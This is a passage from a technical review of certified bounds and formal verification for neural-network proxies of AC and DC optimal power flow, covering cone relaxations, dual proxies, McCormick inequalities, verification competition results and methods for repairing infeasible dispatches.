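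In these variables, the active and reactive flows on every line are linear. The difficulty moves into one equation, $w_i w_j = c_{ij}^2 + s_{ij}^2$, which holds because squared sines and cosines add up to one. Jabr's relaxation replaces it with

$$w_i w_j \ge c_{ij}^2 + s_{ij}^2$$

The points that satisfy this inequality form a convex shape called a rotated second-order cone. The basic relaxation drops the requirement that the angle differences around any loop of lines add up to zero.

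The relaxation can allow fictitious losses here too. Suppose both voltages are 1 pu and the angles differ by 10 degrees, so $c$ is 0.985 and $s$ is 0.174. The line's losses are proportional to $w_i + w_j - 2c_{ij}$, which is 0.030. The inequality also allows $c$ to be 0.9 with $w_i$, $w_j$ and $s$ unchanged, which would make the losses more than six times as high. No pair of voltages can produce that combination.

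*Activate the Dual Cones* (Rafiei and Chevalier, 2026) computes certified lower bounds on cost from this relaxation. The multipliers for each cone constraint must also lie in a cone, and the paper proves that the best multipliers always lie on that cone's surface. For each constraint, one multiplier can therefore be calculated from the others, which simplifies the problem.

The calculation divides by a number that may be close to zero, so they add a small constant to the denominator to keep the solver stable. This makes the multipliers slightly infeasible, so the supposed lower bound can rise above the optimum of the relaxation, as the 2,900 dollars did earlier. To correct this, they move the finished multipliers back into the cone and recompute the bound, which took less than a millisecond on every grid.

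Rafiei and Chevalier tested grids of 3 to 1,354 buses. With the general-purpose solver Knitro, the certified bound on the largest grid was within 0.01% of the relaxation's optimum. Computing it took 15.6 seconds, compared with 704 seconds for the unsimplified dual with Knitro. A specialized commercial solver solved the relaxation in 3.4 seconds, and Rafiei and Chevalier don't claim their method is faster. Ipopt, another general-purpose solver, reached its iteration limit on the largest grid, and the resulting bound was 18% below the relaxation's optimum. The bound was still valid, because the correction doesn't depend on the solver finishing. These gaps are all relative to the relaxation, so the true AC-OPF optimum could be further from the bounds.

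### Learned bounds

A neural network can also predict the multipliers. Van Hentenryck calls a model that returns valid lower bounds this way a *dual proxy*. On the toy grid, the network would predict $\mu$, and a formula would then give the largest permissible $\lambda$. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* provides such completion formulas for broad classes of problems with cone constraints, so the completed multipliers are dual feasible whatever the network predicts.

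A bad prediction from a dual proxy loosens the bound but never makes it false, so nobody needs to verify the neural network. With the proxies in the previous sections, a bad prediction could overload a line, and only a proof about the neural network could rule that out. However, the dual proxy's bound only concerns cost.

The first dual proxies for AC-OPF used Jabr's relaxation, so their bounds could never be tighter than that relaxation's. In *Dual Conic Proxy for Semidefinite Relaxation of AC Optimal Power Flow*, Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) built one for the semidefinite relaxation, which is tighter but much harder to solve. They trained it without solved examples, on grids of up to 500 buses. It was several orders of magnitude faster than a leading solver for the same relaxation, and its bounds could be tighter than those from weaker relaxations. Klamkin and colleagues include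 complete dual solutions in their public datasets, partly so that researchers can train such models and check predicted dispatches against the bounds.

### Bounds on products

Violations need a different set of tools. Active power at a bus is a sum of products of voltages and currents, and a verifier has to know how large each product can get. The standard answer is a set of four inequalities named after McCormick. If $x$ lies between $x^{\min}$ and $x^{\max}$, and $y$ between $y^{\min}$ and $y^{\max}$, then $z = xy$ satisfies

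$$z \ge x^{\min} y + x\,y^{\min} - x^{\min} y^{\min}, \qquad z \ge x^{\max} y + x\,y^{\max} - x^{\max} y^{\max}$$

$$z \le x^{\min} y + x\,y^{\max} - x^{\min} y^{\max}, \qquad z \le x^{\max} y + x\,y^{\min} - x^{\max} y^{\min}$$

Each inequality comes from multiplying two bounds. Since $x - x^{\min}$ and $y - y^{\min}$ can't be negative, neither can their product, and expanding that product gives the first inequality. Together, the four inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the product over those ranges.

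The inequalities are tighter when the ranges of $x$ and $y$ are narrower. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then at $x = y = 1$ the inequalities allow $z$ to be anywhere from 0.99 to 1.01, though the real product is 1. If both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, they allow 0.96 to 1.04. Doubling both ranges quadruples the width of the interval for $z$, because that width at the midpoint is half the product of the widths of the two ranges.

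This helps explain why bounds on generator power can be so loose. On Giraud and colleagues' low-reactance line, for example, a small error in voltage changes the current by about 50 pu. Suppose the current can range from −50 to 50 pu and the voltage from 0.9 to 1.1 pu. When the voltage is 1 pu and the current is zero, their product is zero, but the McCormick inequalities allow any value from −5 to 5 pu. With the usual power reference of 100 MVA, this one product on one line can be off by up to 500 MW in either direction.

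Tighter voltage limits help twice because they also narrow the ranges of the currents, which are calculated from the voltages. Giraud and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities during training. For the final certificates, they give the nonlinear equations to the verifier, which does its own relaxation and splitting.

### Bounds on a voltage's magnitude

Limits on voltage apply to its magnitude, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are its two components. Giraud and colleagues avoid the square root during training with an estimate that is never too low:

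$$\max(|a|, |b|) + (\sqrt{2} - 1)\min(|a|, |b|)$$

The estimate is linear once we know which component is larger and the sign of each. Since $\max(a, b) = b + \max(0, a - b)$, we can compute the estimate using only ReLUs and sums, which bound propagation already handles.

The estimate is exact at angles of 0 and 45 degrees and least accurate halfway between. For a voltage of 1 pu at 22.5 degrees, the components are 0.924 and 0.383, and the estimate is 1.082, about 8% too high. The larger of $\max(|a|, |b|)$ and $(|a| + |b|)/\sqrt{2}$ gives a matching estimate that is never too high and at worst about 8% too low.

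An 8% error is large when voltages must stay between 0.90 and 1.10 pu. At 22.5 degrees, the estimate for an acceptable voltage of 1.02 pu is 1.104 pu, so a verifier relying on the estimate alone couldn't certify that bus, however well the network performed. A conservative estimate does less harm in training, where it only has to push the voltages in the right direction.

### Certified error for learned AC power flow

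Researchers had trouble combining the AC equations with an exact encoding of a neural network. In one attempt on a 39-bus grid, the solver couldn't determine the worst-case line overload within five hours. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) responded by addressing a simpler problem in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*. Their networks predict power injections, squared voltages and squared currents from the voltages at every bus, rather than choosing a dispatch. The exact equations can also calculate these quantities. They aimed to bound the largest difference between the predicted and exact values, with loads varying by 50% in either direction.

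Their method replaces every product $x_i x_j$ with a new variable $X_{ij}$, which makes the quadratic equations linear. Requiring the new variables to equal the products would be nonconvex, so they impose the weaker condition that a matrix containing $x$ and $X$ is positive semidefinite. With a single variable, this means $X \ge x^2$, the same relaxation we used for the losses on a line. They treat the binary variables for the ReLUs similarly.

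On its own, this relaxation is far too loose, and the error can be unbounded because nothing limits $X$. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis tighten it by multiplying pairs of known inequalities, as in McCormick's derivation. A network for a 14-bus grid has 398 inequalities and so 158,404 products, too many to include. They therefore solve the problem with a few, find the products that the solution violates most, add those and solve again. In one example, adding 32 products over four rounds made about 2,500 others hold automatically. Each round can only lower the bound, which never falls below the true worst error.

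The table compares these bounds with those of Gurobi, a commercial solver, which ran on the exact problem for the same amount of time. A ratio above 1 means that Gurobi's bound was looser. The averages cover five buses on each grid.

| Buses | Hidden neurons | Ratio for active power | Ratio for reactive power | Approximate time per bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 12 seconds |
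| 57 | 50 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 5 minutes |
| 118 | 75 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 13 minutes |
| 200 | 100 | 948.6 | 273.0 | 40 minutes |

Gurobi did better in some of the comparisons on the three smaller grids. When the quadratic part of the problem was already convex, as in one test on squared voltage, it found the exact answer almost 100 times faster. The enormous ratios for 200 buses are probably due more to Gurobi's lack of progress there than to the quality of the new bounds. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis chose not to assess whether the bounds were small enough to be useful, so the results compare two ways of proving a bound and don't show that the networks were accurate.

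The method's largest matrix had 599 rows, and they expected much larger ones to be impractical. The solver also failed to converge properly in several tests, even with looser tolerances. At the time, they argued that the leading verifiers weren't suited to quadratic equations. GenBaB later added support for such equations, and Giraud and colleagues' certificates for 793 buses rely on bound propagation instead.

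### Worst-case load shedding under learned line switching

During wildfire season, operators may switch off lines that could start a fire, at the risk of cutting off customers. Choosing the best lines takes a solver more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, even with the cone relaxation. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to choose the lines instead, then looked for the conditions under which a network's choices would force operators to disconnect the most load.

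This is a problem with two opposing sides. One side picks the inputs that cause the most damage: each load within 25% of its normal value, the fire risk of the lines, and the weight given to that risk. The network switches lines in response. The other side redispatches the generators to keep as many customers connected as possible. In short,

$$\max_{\text{inputs}} \ \min_{\text{redispatch}} \ \text{load shed}$$

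The redispatch has to obey the AC equations, which Chevalier and colleagues replace with the cone relaxation. Taking the dual then turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which combines with the outer maximum into one problem. Any feasible solution to that problem gives a valid bound, so a local optimum is good enough.

However, Chevalier and colleagues can prove only that a network could cause at least a certain amount of load shedding, not that it could never cause more. Relaxing the physics gives operators options that they don't really have, so the relaxation can understate how much load they must shed. The local search may also miss worse inputs.

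The researchers tested four networks on each of three grids, with 14, 24 and 118 buses. The largest network had almost 10 million parameters, and every search took about half a minute or less. The optimizer had treated lines as partly switched on, because the networks output a probability for each line. Real lines are either on or off, so the researchers rounded the decisions and solved the redispatch again. For the smallest network on the 118-bus grid, rounding nearly tripled the load shed.

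After rounding, the searches found between 1.15 and 3.6 times as much shedding as the worst of 100 random samples. That is a weak baseline, and on the 118-bus grid the researchers also discarded samples for which they couldn't solve the redispatch. They attribute those failures to how they formulated the model, but some of the discarded samples might have been severe cases.

To check these results, the researchers computed the load shedding twice for each set of rounded decisions. The relaxation gives a lower limit, and the full AC equations give an amount that a real redispatch could achieve. The two were practically identical in ten of the twelve cases, and the largest difference was 3%. So for those particular inputs, we know almost exactly how much load operators would have to shed.

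In the example that Chevalier and colleagues examined, the search for damaging inputs raised most active loads to their upper limits but lowered most reactive loads. Their explanation is that lower reactive demand leads the network to switch off more lines, which leaves too little capacity for the active demand.

Chevalier and colleagues suggest adding a relaxation of the neural network to get a ceiling on the shedding. That would cover the inputs that a local search misses, but the relaxed redispatch would still understate the shedding. A ceiling would also need an upper limit on how much the operators have to shed, which could come from a restriction that contains only redispatches they can carry out.

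*Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, in which an attacker disconnects a limited number of lines. It uses a neural network to estimate how much load the operators would have to shed, and combines the network with relaxed AC equations. On grids of 14 and 118 buses, the method came within 5.8% of conventional methods on average and took less than a minute. That may be accurate enough for deciding which lines to protect. But the network's estimate can be too high or too low, so the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst case.

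## How large a grid and network can be verified?

The number of buses does not reliably predict how hard a proof will be. When Nellikkath and colleagues computed worst-case power imbalances for DC-OPF proxies, the solver needed 7,595 seconds, just over two hours, on a 300-bus grid but only 147 seconds on a 1,354-bus grid. Both proxies had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the one for the larger grid had more ReLUs in total because the researchers added two per generator to keep each generator's output within its limits.

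### What makes a proof expensive

A ReLU is undecided if its input is positive at some loads in the operating domain and negative at others. Only undecided ReLUs need relaxing or splitting, so they account for much of the computation.

ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, isolates this effect. It rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are undecided, which makes the network harder to verify without changing its output for any input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a problem set made with this tool. In this annual competition, the organizers run research teams' verifiers on shared problems.

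Parameter count can also mislead about how hard a network is to verify. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled only 123 of 200 questions about two classifiers with roughly 70,000 parameters each. The comparison is loose because the second set of questions excludes the easiest cases. But the small classifiers are transformers, which multiply computed values together, so they pose the same difficulty as AC-OPF.

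If a network has few inputs, a verifier can cut the input domain into small boxes and check each one. The competition includes 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons but only five inputs. Some of the original attempts to prove properties of these networks took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. An AC-OPF proxy for a grid with 503 loads has 1,006 inputs, the active and reactive power of each load, which is far too many for this method to work.

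More inputs also leave more neurons undecided. In the earlier example with 99 customers, random totals stay close to 80 MW, so a neuron that switches at 70 MW would almost never switch in a test. But the total can be anywhere from 60 to 100 MW, so the verifier has to consider both states.

A narrower domain makes verification easier because more neurons are always on or always off within it. The neuron in the one-neuron network switches at a load of 78.9 MW, so it can be on or off when the load ranges from 60 to 100 MW but is always on when the load ranges from 80 to 100 MW. The neurons that can still switch have narrower input ranges, which makes their relaxations tighter.

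Adding buses to a grid mostly adds limits to check, and each check may be no harder than before. The current on a line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, and each voltage has two components. If a network predicts voltages, the verifier therefore needs only four of its outputs to check a line's current, however many buses there are. A grid with thousands of lines still needs thousands of these checks. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) combines them by adding ReLU layers that compute the largest violation, so that α,β-CROWN can check all the lines together. In some tests this was more than 100 times faster than Gurobi.

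### DC-OPF on up to 2,869 buses

In their 2024 study, Nellikkath and colleagues gave Gurobi up to five hours to find each exact worst case, with help from gradient search and α,β-CROWN's bounds on each neuron. The proxies had 50 neurons in each of three hidden layers, or 100 for the largest grid. Every load could vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

The table shows how far the solver got. Imbalances are percentages of the grid's maximum load, and overloads are percentages of the line's capacity.

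| Buses | Loads | Imbalance: worst in the dataset | Worst found | Proven limit | Overload: worst found | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 199 | 6.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 793 | 507 | 8.7 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 36.2 | 64.3 |
| 1,354 | 674 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2,869 | 1,485 | 11.9 | 23.0 | 77.8 | 42.5 | 123.5 |

The results for 300 and 1,354 buses are exact. For the other two grids, the solver ran out of time with a wide gap between the worst violation it had found and the limit it could prove. On the largest grid, which has a maximum load of 132,000 MW, the worst-case imbalance between production and demand is between 30,000 MW and 103,000 MW. The upper bound is too high to be useful, but the lower bound is enough to rule out running the proxy unsupervised, even though its average imbalance on test data was only 0.21%.

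Ordinary testing did much better on some grids than on others. The worst of the 10,000 sampled load patterns came within 1% of the true maximum on the 1,354-bus grid, but on the 2,869-bus grid the worst sample reached only about half the value that the gradient search found.

Most of the improvement in the proven limits came from tighter bounds on each neuron. α,β-CROWN computed these bounds, taking up to 10 seconds per ReLU. With interval bounds instead, the solver could only prove a limit of 48.3% on the 1,354-bus grid in five hours. The effect was weaker on the 2,869-bus grid, where the limit fell from 93.5% to 77.8%. Adding further constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten the relaxation didn't help and sometimes made the results worse on the larger grids.

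A better formulation can help as much as a better solver. Finding the largest cost gap used to require the conditions for an optimal dispatch as part of the encoding, and with them Venzke and colleagues' solver could not finish on 162 or 300 buses. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024), by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, removes those conditions. If $\hat p(d)$ is the proxy's dispatch at loads $d$, the problem becomes

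$$\max_{d,\;p} \;\; c^{\top}\hat p(d) - c^{\top}p \qquad \text{where } p \text{ is any feasible dispatch for } d$$

The solver chooses both the loads and the comparison dispatch $p$. Because it maximizes the difference in cost, it always chooses the cheapest feasible $p$, so the problem no longer needs explicit optimality conditions or the binary variables that encoded them. The same argument works for nonconvex problems, where no simple test for optimality exists.

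### Training a network that is easier to verify

Giraud and colleagues tackled AC-OPF in October 2025 by changing the networks as well as the verification. Two networks can produce identical outputs and still differ greatly in what a verifier can prove about them. For example, the line in the one-neuron network never carries more than 81 MW. Adding two neurons that both compute $\max(0, d - 80)$, with output weights of 100 and −100, doesn't change the flow, because they cancel at every load. But CROWN relaxes each ReLU separately. It uses the relaxation's upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling. With its usual slopes, CROWN can then prove only that the flow stays below 2,077 MW.

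Nobody would build that network on purpose, but ordinary training does nothing to prevent large weights that nearly cancel. The remedy is to include the certified bound in the quantity that training minimizes. If $\bar\nu_{c,n}$ is CROWN's upper limit on the violation of limit $n$ in class $c$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \Lambda \sum_{c} \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{n} \bar\nu_{c,n}$$

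The first term covers prediction errors and violations on the training cases, and the second covers the whole operating domain, with its importance set by the weight $\Lambda$. The classes are active power, reactive power, voltage and line current, and $N_c$ is the number of limits in each class. CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so the training software can calculate how each network weight affects them and adjust the weights to lower them, which improves the guarantee regardless of why the bounds fall.

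The order of training matters because the bounds depend on each other. For the first 50 passes through the data, the network learns only from the training cases. The penalties on voltages and line currents start then, and those on generator power start after pass 300. Power is a product of voltage and current, so its bounds are very loose until the ranges of both have narrowed. The researchers refresh the relaxations every 50 passes, and halfway through training they set half of the network's weights to zero. This tightens the bounds further, since a missing connection contributes no error. They use plain CROWN throughout training, because optimizing its slopes at every step would take too long, and use the full α,β-CROWN only for the final certificates.

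The researchers tested the method on two kinds of network. A *power network* predicts the active power and voltage setting of every generator, and a power-flow solver computes the rest of the grid's state. A *voltage network* predicts the two components of the voltage at every bus, and a few multiplications then give all the currents and powers. Predicting components instead of magnitudes and angles avoids sines and cosines. On the 793-bus grid, the power network has 176 outputs and 100 neurons in each of three hidden layers. The voltage network has 1,586 outputs, 250 neurons per hidden layer, and about 775,000 weights before half of them become zero.

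The data for each grid came from 55,000 load patterns. Loads in these patterns tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, whereas the certificates allow every load to vary independently.

### What the drop from 3,820 to 4.66 pu means

The table compares voltage networks trained with and without the worst-case penalty. Each cell gives the violation in per unit, first for standard training and then for training with the penalty. Sampled figures are the largest violations among 5,000 test cases.

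| Buses | Active power, sampled | Active power, certified | Voltage, sampled | Voltage, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.44 / 0.13 |
| 118 | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 1.32 / 0.38 |
| 300 | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 2.73 / 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 53.0 / 0.35 |

On the 793-bus grid, the certified bound on active power fell by a factor of about 820 and the bound on voltage by a factor of about 150. The bound on reactive power fell from 3,559 to 6.72 pu, and the bound on line current fell from 38.33 to 2.12 pu. On the 57-bus grid, the bound on line violations reached zero, which proves that no load pattern in the domain makes the predicted voltages overload a line.

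The first figures give very little information about the network. A violation of 3,820 pu would be 382,000 MW, or 29 times the nominal load of the entire grid. Giraud and colleagues say the bounds for the standard networks exploded, and they consider it impractical to verify those networks' generator limits. The two cancelling neurons also produced a loose bound, 2,077 MW on a line that never carries more than 81 MW.

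So the large drop mainly shows that the second network is easier to verify, and it is less clear whether it is also safer. On test data, the largest active-power violation hardly changed, and the largest voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu. The true worst-case voltage violation is between 0.01 and 53 pu under standard training and between 0.05 and 0.35 pu with the penalty, so it may have fallen a great deal or risen. A gradient search on both networks for loads that cause large violations, like the one Nellikkath and colleagues ran, would give much better lower limits and could help determine which happened.

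Giraud and colleagues argue that bounds this much tighter, with little loss of accuracy, show that the network has learned the set of feasible solutions more precisely. That may be true, but the sampled violations offer little support for it. The earlier DC-OPF study by Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis is stronger evidence that training can reduce the worst case itself, because its worst cases were exact.

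The tighter bounds place the true worst-case violation of active power limits on the 118-bus grid between 1.48 and 2.32 pu. Even a better verifier couldn't guarantee that this network's violations stay below 148 MW, because one test case already exceeds the generators' limits by that much. Before the penalty, the range was 1.21 to 70.98 pu, too wide for an engineer to tell whether to improve the verifier or the network.

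The loss averages the bounds over all limits of the same type, so training can leave a few bounds high. For the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generator bounds were below 0.5% of the unit's capacity, but one was 10.83%. Penalizing the largest bound might reduce these outliers, but it could also raise the average.

### Why 0.35 pu is too much

If voltage-limit violations are bounded at 0.35 pu, the voltage at a bus with limits of 0.90 and 1.10 pu could still rise to 1.45 pu or fall to 0.55 pu. Equipment would disconnect long before the voltage reached either value.

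Operators could work with a small nonzero bound by adding a safety margin. If the proven worst-case violation were 0.01 pu, they could train and certify the network against limits of 0.91 and 1.09 pu, and the real voltages would stay within the permitted range of 0.90 to 1.10 pu. A margin of 0.10 pu or more on each side would leave no usable range, and all four voltage networks have bounds at least that large. The bound for the 57-bus network, for example, is 0.13 pu.

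More computing time might tighten the certificates. The search for each bound stopped after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones, compared with five hours in the DC-OPF study. But time isn't the only obstacle, since the voltage networks' bounds stayed large even on tiny domains.

For generators, Giraud and colleagues suggest a simpler fix, which is to cap the output at its limit. Operators can do this because they control a generator's output directly, whereas they can't set a line flow or the voltage at a distant bus. However, capping a generator changes the power entering the grid, so the voltages differ from those the network predicted. The certificates for voltages and lines apply only to the predicted voltages.

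### Power balance is missing from the certificates

The same problem arises whenever the predicted voltages don't deliver the power that customers draw. The real grid has to serve the actual demand, so its voltages and line flows will differ from the predicted ones. A certificate that the predicted state respects its limits is much less useful if the grid won't be in that state.

The certificates don't cover power balance. The researchers penalized imbalances during training and measured them on the 5,000 test cases, but did not compute a worst-case bound. On the largest grid, 705 of the 793 buses have no generator, and the only evidence about power balance at these buses comes from the test cases. The phrase "all operational constraints" in the paper's abstract refers to the limits on generators, voltages and lines.

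The worst-case penalty also worsened the power balance on this grid. The network with standard training met an average of 89.5% of active and 81.7% of reactive demand at an individual load, while the network trained with the penalty met about 85% and 72%. Giraud and colleagues consider a system-wide mismatch of up to 1% acceptable, and the network trained with the penalty exceeded that limit for both active and reactive power. The balance was better on the smaller grids. On the 57-bus grid, 98.4% of active demand was met at an individual load.

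A verifier could in principle bound these mismatches too, because the power entering at a load bus comes from the same products of voltage and current as the power at a generator. The bounds would probably be about as loose as those for generators, and a mismatch of several hundred megawatts matters more at a bus with no generator to correct it.

Power networks don't have this problem, because the power-flow solver balances every bus exactly whenever it finds a solution. However, their certificates cover only the generator settings. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty reduced the bound on active power from 38.86 to 4.11 pu and the bound on generator voltage from 2.83 to 0.09 pu. On the 118-bus grid, the generator-voltage bound reached zero. These are the network's direct outputs, so a cap could keep them within limits without any proof. In the test cases, the predicted active power never violated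 a limit.

Most of the violations that did occur were on lines, for which power networks have no certificate. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation in the test data was 1.20 pu under standard training and 1.77 pu with the penalty. The penalty for power networks doesn't include lines, so better certified bounds for these networks give no assurance about line flows.

### Cost, speed and training time

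The worst-case penalty had little effect on the cost of the predicted dispatch. With the voltage networks, agreement with the solver's cost rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-bus grid and fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid. With the power networks, agreement didn't change on any grid.

The penalty doesn't affect speed either, because it applies only during training. The 793-bus voltage network was about 60,000 times faster than PyPower, an open-source solver written in Python. The power network was only 140 times faster, because it still needs a power-flow calculation for each case. Both ratios would probably be lower against an optimized commercial solver.

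The penalty moderately increases training time for the voltage networks. The 793-bus network took 28.3 hours instead of 19.9, an increase of 42%, and the 57-bus network took 12% longer. The power networks took about the same time with or without the penalty. The two larger grids required ordinary processors instead of graphics processors because of the memory and numerical precision needed to compute the bounds.

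A day of training is easy to accept for planning studies, where engineers might use one model for weeks, but not for a proxy that has to keep up with hourly changes in the grid's layout.

### AC-OPF in the verification competition

Results from the annual competition appear more encouraging. Its AC-OPF problems come from researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The 2026 set had 69 instances with an average limit of ten minutes. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 68 of them, proving 62 properties and finding counterexamples to the other six.

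The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 66 instances. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Results then drop steeply, to 70% for NeuralSAT, 58% for PyRAT and 28% for NNV. AC-OPF is evidently still hard for most verifiers. The top score reflects years of work on nonlinear functions, particularly by the α,β-CROWN team.

Participation in the AC-OPF problems has grown since 2024, when the contest first had two tracks. Four of that year's eight teams did not enter them, according to the tool descriptions in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). In 2025, the problems were in the extended track, which holds problems that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*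 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists NeuralSAT as entering only the main track, so the tool did not attempt the AC-OPF problems that year. In 2026, the problems were in the main track, and NeuralSAT settled 48 of them.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, has also improved on other hard problems. It settled 64.5% of a set of 200 questions about image classifiers in 2025 and 80% in 2026. The questions may differ between years, so part of the increase could be due to chance.

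The AC-OPF networks in the competition have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and from 22 to 402 inputs, for 11 to 201 loads. Each network has two parts. The first predicts a solution using ReLUs, and the second calculates how far that solution violates a constraint, using squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions). The second part exists because the competition's original file format couldn't express trigonometric functions in a property. The properties cover generator limits, voltage limits, line limits and power balance, the last of which Giraud and colleagues left out of their certificates.

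Each instance allows only small perturbations around one load profile for which a feasible AC-OPF solution is known to exist. Over such a small region, most ReLUs stay either on or off and the products and sines are nearly linear, so the verifier avoids much of the difficulty that Giraud and colleagues faced when every load could vary between 60% and 100%.

The choice of perturbations and thresholds makes the instances even less representative. The researchers adjusted both until a simple gradient search could not easily find a counterexample, so the set favors properties that are likely to be true. The 98.6% is the share of questions the tool could answer, not how often a proxy respects the grid's limits. A proven property may still permit a violation up to the chosen threshold.

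Covering a whole domain with local proofs would take too many of them. If each proof allowed every load to vary by one percentage point in either direction, covering the range from 60% to 100% for 99 loads would take more than $10^{128}$ proofs.

A small region can still be enough for some purposes. An operator planning for a particular hour has a forecast for each load and some idea of how wrong it may be. A proof that covers the forecast and its likely errors would apply to most of what could happen in that hour, and ten minutes is often fast enough for day-ahead planning. The region would have to be wide enough to cover forecast errors at individual buses, which are usually larger in percentage terms than errors in total demand. The operator would also have to rerun the verifier for every new forecast.

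## Can constraints be enforced on each output instead?

A proof about a neural network has to cover every input in the operating domain, but an operator uses one dispatch at a time. Engineers can instead skip the proof and run calculations that correct or reject each dispatch before the operator uses it.

The one-neuron network, which puts 81 MW on an 80 MW line when the load is 100 MW, needs only one such calculation. Suppose we raise its local output $g$ to at least $d - 80$, where $d$ is the load:

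$$g' = \max(g,\ d - 80)$$

The line now carries $d - g'$, which cannot exceed 80 MW. At a load of 100 MW, local output rises from 19 to 20 MW and the overload disappears. The one-line proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining.

The rule assumes that the local generator can produce 20 MW. It also doesn't correct costly mistakes. At a load of 80 MW, for example, the network runs the expensive local generator at 1 MW when it could be off. The rule doesn't change this dispatch because it breaks no limit.

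### Clipping and completion

*Clipping* moves any output that is outside its own limits to the nearest limit. It takes almost no time and always enforces limits on a single generator, but it can break constraints that link several generators. Suppose plant A on the triangular toy grid has a capacity of 60 MW, and the prediction is 63 MW for A and 27 MW for B, which together meet the 90 MW load. Clipping A to 60 MW leaves the load 3 MW short.

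*Completion* enforces the power balance by predicting only some of the variables and calculating the rest from the equations. Venzke and colleagues used a form of completion that leaves one generator to make up the difference, which can push that generator past its limits. When Chen and colleagues tested this design, it met demand within the generator limits in every test case on a 300-bus grid, but in only 1% of cases on a 6,470-bus model of the French grid. Completion also requires the same generator to be available every time, which isn't realistic when plants switch on and off.

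The DC3 method takes gradient steps after completion to reduce any remaining violations. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) describes its AC-OPF solutions as near-optimal and feasible, but a fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee feasibility. On the French grid, only 9% of DC3's dispatches were feasible after 200 steps, although the typical remaining mismatch was 3 MW.

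### Projection

*Projection* replaces a prediction $\hat p$ with the nearest feasible dispatch:

$$\min_{p}\ \|p - \hat p\|^2 \quad \text{where } p \text{ satisfies every constraint}$$

The feasible dispatches in DC-OPF form a convex set, so exactly one of them is nearest to the model's output, and a solver can reliably find it. If a load has any feasible dispatch, projection returns one.

On the toy grid, projection turns the dispatch of 63 and 27 MW into 60 and 30 MW, which happens to be the cheapest feasible dispatch. Projection would not change a prediction of 55 and 35 MW, because it is already feasible, even though it costs 2,500 dollars an hour instead of 2,400.

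However, every prediction now requires solving an optimization problem. Liu and colleagues' projection on a 300-bus grid took about 11 milliseconds per case, while Chen and colleagues' solver needed about 12 milliseconds to solve a 300-bus problem from scratch. The comparison is rough because the hardware and the exact problems differed, but a full projection may save little time over solving the original problem.

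### Scaling toward a known point

If we know a dispatch that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, we can move the prediction toward it until the violations disappear. Suppose the known dispatch on the toy grid is 50 MW from A and 40 MW from B, and the network predicts 63 MW and 27 MW. The points halfway and three quarters of the way from the known dispatch to the prediction are both feasible, but at seven eighths the line from A to C would carry 50.5 MW, which is too much. Continuing to halve the interval leads to 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B.

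Chen and colleagues' proportional repair is a similar idea, but it moves the prediction toward a corner where every generator is at its maximum or minimum. If the predicted total $P$ falls short of demand $D$ and total capacity is $C$, each generator moves the same fraction of the way to its maximum:

$$\tilde p = (1 - \eta)\,\hat p + \eta\, p^{\max}, \qquad \eta = \frac{D - P}{C - P}$$

For example, suppose two plants have capacities of 100 and 50 MW and predicted outputs of 60 and 20 MW, and demand is 94 MW. The shortage is 14 MW and the spare capacity is 70 MW, so $\eta$ is 0.2 and the outputs become 68 and 26 MW. Each new output is a weighted average of two permitted values, so it stays within the permitted range.

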